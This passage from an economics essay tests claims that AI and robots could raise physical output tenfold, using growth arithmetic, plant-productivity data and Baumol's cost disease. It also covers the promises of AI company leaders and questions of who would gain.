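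Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He does not derive the figure, but a rough check supports it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and about a quarter of its GDP, so its output per person is about six times the world average, or about four times after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. A household that consumes two to three times the American average therefore consumes roughly 8 to 18 times the world average. The benchmark leaves out things people might want once they became cheap, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

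If output grows by a fraction g each year, a tenfold rise takes ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years. At a continuous rate g, it takes 2.30/g years.

| Growth rate | Years until output is ten times larger |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 78 |
| 10 percent a year | 24 |
| 20 percent a year | 13 |
| 0.32 a year, continuous | 7 |

The rate in the last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* and applies to a fully automated economy whose plants run round the clock. In that economy, mining needs twice as much capital as today, new buildings take six months to come into use, and households consume enough of the output to cut growth from 0.59 to 0.32.

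Those seven years begin only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In Binder's transition model, with half of output invested and a half-year delay, electricity output quadruples in 6.6 years. A further 2.5-fold rise at 0.32 a year takes another 2.9 years. Tenfold output would therefore arrive about nine and a half years after full automation, which fits Binder's estimate of about a decade.

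But the model covers only the United States. If no other country automated, American industry would have to grow about 40-fold to multiply world output by ten, which would take another four years. Household consumption would also grow less than output at first. If people consumed half of output instead of today's roughly four fifths, tenfold output would give them about six times as much as they have now, until the owners of the machine factories switched to making consumer goods.

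### Running today's plants better

AI could raise output long before robots can do every job. It could improve design, scheduling, quality control and management while people keep doing the physical work.

Suppose a machine runs for 70 percent of its scheduled hours, at 80 percent of its rated speed, and 95 percent of its parts are good. It produces 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 53 percent, of its maximum output. AI might predict breakdowns, arrange for materials to arrive on time and spot defects early. If that raised the three figures to 90, 95 and 99 percent, the same machine would produce 85 percent of its maximum, an increase in output of 59 percent.

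At 3 percent growth a year, a gain of 59 percent equals about 16 years of progress. But it comes only once, because a machine that already produces 85 percent of its maximum has little left to gain. To sustain fast growth, people would have to keep finding improvements of the same size or remove the need for workers.

### The estimate of a tenfold gain

Forethought expects much more from AI-directed human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, which would meet Binder's benchmark without any robots. They multiply three factors:

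- Individual workers become twice as productive.
- Firms become three times as productive because AI runs them better.
- The physical workforce doubles as people leave desk jobs.

The product is 12, which they round down to ten.

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies among workers in the same job. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study found a ratio of 1.9. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI instructions could bring ordinary workers up to this level, which only about one worker in 740 now reaches.

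They also cite a study in which the best workers are 25 times as productive as the median. If that were typical, a factor of 2 would be far too low. But in much factory work the machine sets the pace, so nobody could produce 25 times as much as the person at the next machine.

Instructions also cannot replace all skill. An AI could tell a welder the right current and angle, but the welder still has to hold the torch steady. The AI would also need to know things that experienced workers notice, such as which machine drifts out of alignment on hot days. Cameras and microphones could capture some of this.

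For the second factor, Forethought uses three papers on productivity differences between firms. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would make it 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Forethought uses two standard deviations rather than three because AI would improve physical equipment more slowly than management.

The third factor is plausible in terms of the number of people available, since only about 30 percent of Americans do physical work. The new workers would still need training, tools and somewhere to work.

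### What American plant data suggest

Binder allows much less for better management. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Binder uses a 2019 study by Bloom and colleagues to judge how much of that lead AI could give other plants. Management practices, research, spending on information technology and workers' education account for about a third of the differences between plants. The rest reflects things like pricing, location and measurement error, which better management would not change.

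In the Bureau's data, a plant at the 90th percentile is about 2.2 times as productive as one at the 10th. If productivity follows the usual log-normal pattern, a plant z standard deviations above the average is about e^(0.31 × z) times as productive as an average one.

| Assumption | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Forethought's figure | 3 times |
| Two standard deviations, using the American plant data | 1.9 times |
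| 90th percentile (1.28 standard deviations) | 1.5 times |
| A third of the gap to the 90th percentile | 1.14 times |

Weighting plants by size lowers the last figure to about 1.12. Binder assumes a gain of 10 percent outside manufacturing.

Each step down the table replaces an optimistic assumption with a more cautious one. Forethought uses studies with a wider spread between firms, aims for a higher level, and assumes that AI can close the whole gap. The assumption about how much of the gap AI can close matters most and has the least evidence. Statisticians have measured how much plants differ, but the data do not show what would happen if the average plant received excellent advice. Bloom and colleagues' figure of a third is a correlation, and well-managed plants may also have other advantages. But AI might invent methods that no plant uses today, which neither estimate includes.

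The tenfold estimate also counts some gains twice. Productive firms tend to employ better workers, so part of the productivity gap between firms comes from differences between workers, which the first factor already counts.

Machines set another limit. Twice as many workers with twice the skill cannot produce four times as much if they have to share the same equipment. The formula used earlier for two inputs gives a rough idea of the effect. With a weight of 0.65 on labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5,

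rise in output = F / (0.65/W + 0.35),

where F is the gain in firms' productivity and W is the increase in effective labour (the number of workers times their skill).

| Assumptions | F | W | Rise in output with the same machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors | 3 | 4 | 5.9 times |
| American plant data, whole gap of two standard deviations closed | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 times |
| American plant data, a third of the gap to the 90th percentile closed | 1.14 | 3.2 | 2.1 times |

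Night shifts would ease the limit by keeping machines running longer, but many steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night. In its note estimating how fast factories could reproduce, Forethought calls a sixfold gain from AI "aggressive" for the related reason that new factories are hard to build quickly.

A doubling to quadrupling of physical output therefore has better support than a tenfold rise, and even a doubling would require a great many people to change jobs. The gain would still be enormous, equal to 23 to 47 years of growth at 3 percent a year. At that rate, reaching ten times today's output would take another 54 years after a doubling, or 31 years after a quadrupling.

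The gain could be larger in poor countries, because their firms are further from the best methods. An employer in India, for example, might hire workers with little training and use AI to make them far more productive. This matters for the tenfold benchmark, because most people below it live outside rich countries. But poor roads, power cuts and weak courts also keep output low, and an AI managing a factory could not fix those.

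### Evidence from actual production

Meta's faster-hardening concrete improves a physical process, but it is only one material, and its hardening time does not show how much sooner builders finished the data centre.

National statistics have the opposite weakness. They cover the whole economy, so they cannot show how much of a rise in productivity came from AI, or from factories rather than offices. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that American data for 2025 show a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". In the first phase, companies spend heavily on reorganising themselves around a new technology, which can lower measured productivity. In the second, they see the benefits. Brynjolfsson has a bet that depends on productivity growth averaging 1.8 percent in the 2020s. Even if he wins,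 output per worker growing at that rate would take 129 years to rise tenfold.

A better test would have AI direct some randomly chosen production lines or building crews and compare them with the rest over several months. Researchers would need to measure how many finished goods passed inspection, as well as the speed of individual tasks. In software, most of the gain from AI tools disappeared before release, and a factory could lose much of its gain in the same way.

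### What AI companies promise

Leaders of AI companies often promise abundance without saying how much. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that with both of these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

Altman also describes how this might happen. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. The robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

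A million robots working nonstop at human speed would replace only about four million workers, while American manufacturing alone employs more than 12 million. The robots might run a small supply chain and expand it, but the expansion would take years.

Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) makes a broader and even less specific promise of "sustainable abundance" through electric vehicles, batteries, solar power and the company's Optimus robot. It says that "growth is infinite" and that technology and new ideas can remedy resource shortages. They may remedy a shortage of copper, but waste heat would still limit energy use on Earth.

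Tesla's plan gives no production targets or dates for ending scarcity. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged that it lacked specifics and promised more detail, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025). He predicted that the company's Optimus robot would eventually account for 80 percent of Tesla's value. Tesla's car deliveries were falling at the time, so the company had a strong financial interest in persuading investors that robots would bring abundance.

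Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century, and Amodei suggests that AI advisers might match or exceed what their human planners achieved.

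In this scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present GDP per person in five to ten years. Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies total output by 2.5 in five years and by 6.2 in ten, but population growth would reduce the gain per person. Amodei stresses that this would not happen by default, and notes that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised.

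According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a newer essay by Amodei, from January 2026, suggests that sustained GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent a year is plausible. At those rates, output would rise tenfold in 13 to 24 years. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay also distinguishes between using AI to do the same work with fewer people and using it to do more with the same number. Amodei wants AI companies to steer their customers towards the second. The choice matters for abundance because a factory that doubles its productivity and dismisses half its workers makes no more goods than before.

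### The abundance movement

Altman mentions good governance in brackets, but the abundance movement, an American political movement, treats governance as the main problem. It took its name from a 2022 article by the journalist Derek Thompson, who later wrote the bestselling book *Abundance* with Ezra Klein. The movement's central concerns are housing, energy and transport, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American policy institute.

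In all three, the movement blames public institutions for restricting supply. Zoning rules keep builders from adding homes where people want to live, and permits delay clean energy. American roads and railways cost several times as much per mile as those in other rich countries. The Niskanen Center essay attributes such problems to established interests that shape rules to keep out competitors, and to governments that have imposed so many procedures on themselves that they can no longer carry out projects well.

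These are also areas where better production engineering would help least on its own. A free design for a railway is of little use if the government cannot buy the land. But the evidence on construction suggests better rules would not be enough either, since productivity grew slowly even in lightly regulated states. Reform would let people build more with existing methods and give AI and robots more projects to work on.

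The Niskanen Center essay also argues that a society can have too much of some goods, as rich countries already do with food and online entertainment. It describes freedom from depending on a lifetime of paid work as the most valuable form of abundance. If people took part of a productivity gain as free time, output would rise by less, but they might still be better off. For example, if output per hour doubled and everyone halved their hours, the quantity of goods would not change.

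### What would stay scarce

Even if factories could make goods almost for free, some things would remain expensive. One reason is what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in one industry, wages rise across the economy, so services that need as much labour as before become more expensive relative to goods.

Suppose 100 people make tables or cut hair, and each can produce one table or one haircut an hour. With 50 people in each job, they produce 50 of each an hour, and a haircut costs the same as a table. Then a new method lets each table maker produce ten tables an hour. Barbers would leave to make tables unless they earned as much as table makers, so a haircut now costs as much as ten tables.

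If people still want equal numbers of tables and haircuts, about 9 workers will make tables and 91 will cut hair, producing about 91 of each. The tenfold gain in table-making productivity raises consumption by only 82 percent, and haircuts take up 91 percent of spending. The gain would be larger if people were happy to have more tables and fewer haircuts.

Binder accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but replies that this does not stop physical production from expanding. Full automation would also change how the cost disease works. Factories that employ nobody do not compete with barbers for workers, so they would not push up barbers' wages. The price of a haircut would still buy more tables than before, because tables would be cheaper. But the number of tables a barber could afford would depend on how much people would pay for a human barber.

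Some people clearly do pay for human service. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff in its cafés. The company later decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had encouraged customers to stay. Altman predicts that people will keep caring about other people in a way they do not care about machines.

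Starbucks shows that customers may not want machines to do a job even when machines can do it. It is weaker evidence that jobs customers want people to do could employ most people. Customers who want to sit in a café may value a friendly barista, but they probably do not care whether a person or a machine packed the coffee or drove it to the shop.

Land in popular places would stay scarce too. Even if construction were free, about 40 percent of the price of a new American house would remain, including the cost of the land. If everyone became richer, people would also bid more for the same plots in central San Francisco. Robots could build taller buildings there, but only if the city allowed it.

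Other goods are valuable because few people can have them, such as a front-row seat at a famous concert or the best view in a city. Better production can't give these to everyone, just as it can't make everyone richer than their neighbours. If everyone's income rose tenfold, the price of the seat might rise tenfold as well, and no more people would sit in it.

### Why goods could become dearer first

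Physical goods would probably become more expensive at first, as Binder predicts, because investors would outbid households for them.

Suppose factories make 100 units of goods a month. Households buy 80 and investors buy 20. If AI makes new factories so profitable that investors want 50 units, households can have only 50 until output rises. If households cut their purchases by about 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, prices must rise to about 2.6 times their old level. If idle factories can add 15 units, prices need to rise by only about 50 percent.

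Investors might be willing to pay such prices. A machine that would earn back its cost in one year would take two years if its price doubled, which is still an excellent investment. Buyers of gas turbines are already paying such prices in the data-centre boom.

Prices would fall again as new capacity opened, first for machinery and later for construction and electricity. Households could therefore pay more for building work and power for several years, even while total output grew fast. Shareholders in machine makers would gain from the higher prices, and people living on wages or pensions might be worse off.

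### Who would gain

Ownership matters even more once machines can do most of the work. According to Trammell and Korinek, labour's share of income would shrink, but wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources and the kinds of technology people invented.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If output rises tenfold while labour's share falls to 6 percent, workers as a group still receive 60. Owners receive 940, more than 23 times as much as before. Average income is ten times higher, but someone who owns no capital may be no better off.

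In that economy, redistribution would be cheap for the owners. A 10 percent tax on their income would raise 94, enough to more than double what workers receive, and would still leave owners with over 21 times their starting income. A government could also own some of the machines or give each citizen shares in them.

Binder doubts that governments would necessarily do this. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their rulers. A government with automated factories and weapons would need neither, much as some rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people. Amodei is fairly optimistic that rich democracies would give everyone access to new technologies, because voters would demand it and markets tend to make technologies cheaper. He considers wealth inequality a harder problem. Altman wants superintelligence to be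 cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country. But cheap access to AI would not give people a share of the mines, land and factories that turn its designs into goods.

The same problem exists between countries. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. Countries with minerals or good sites for solar power could sell those to the leading countries or use them to build industries of their own. A country whose main export is cheap labour would lose its customers once robots became cheaper, and would need aid, foreign investment or its own robots to share in the abundance.
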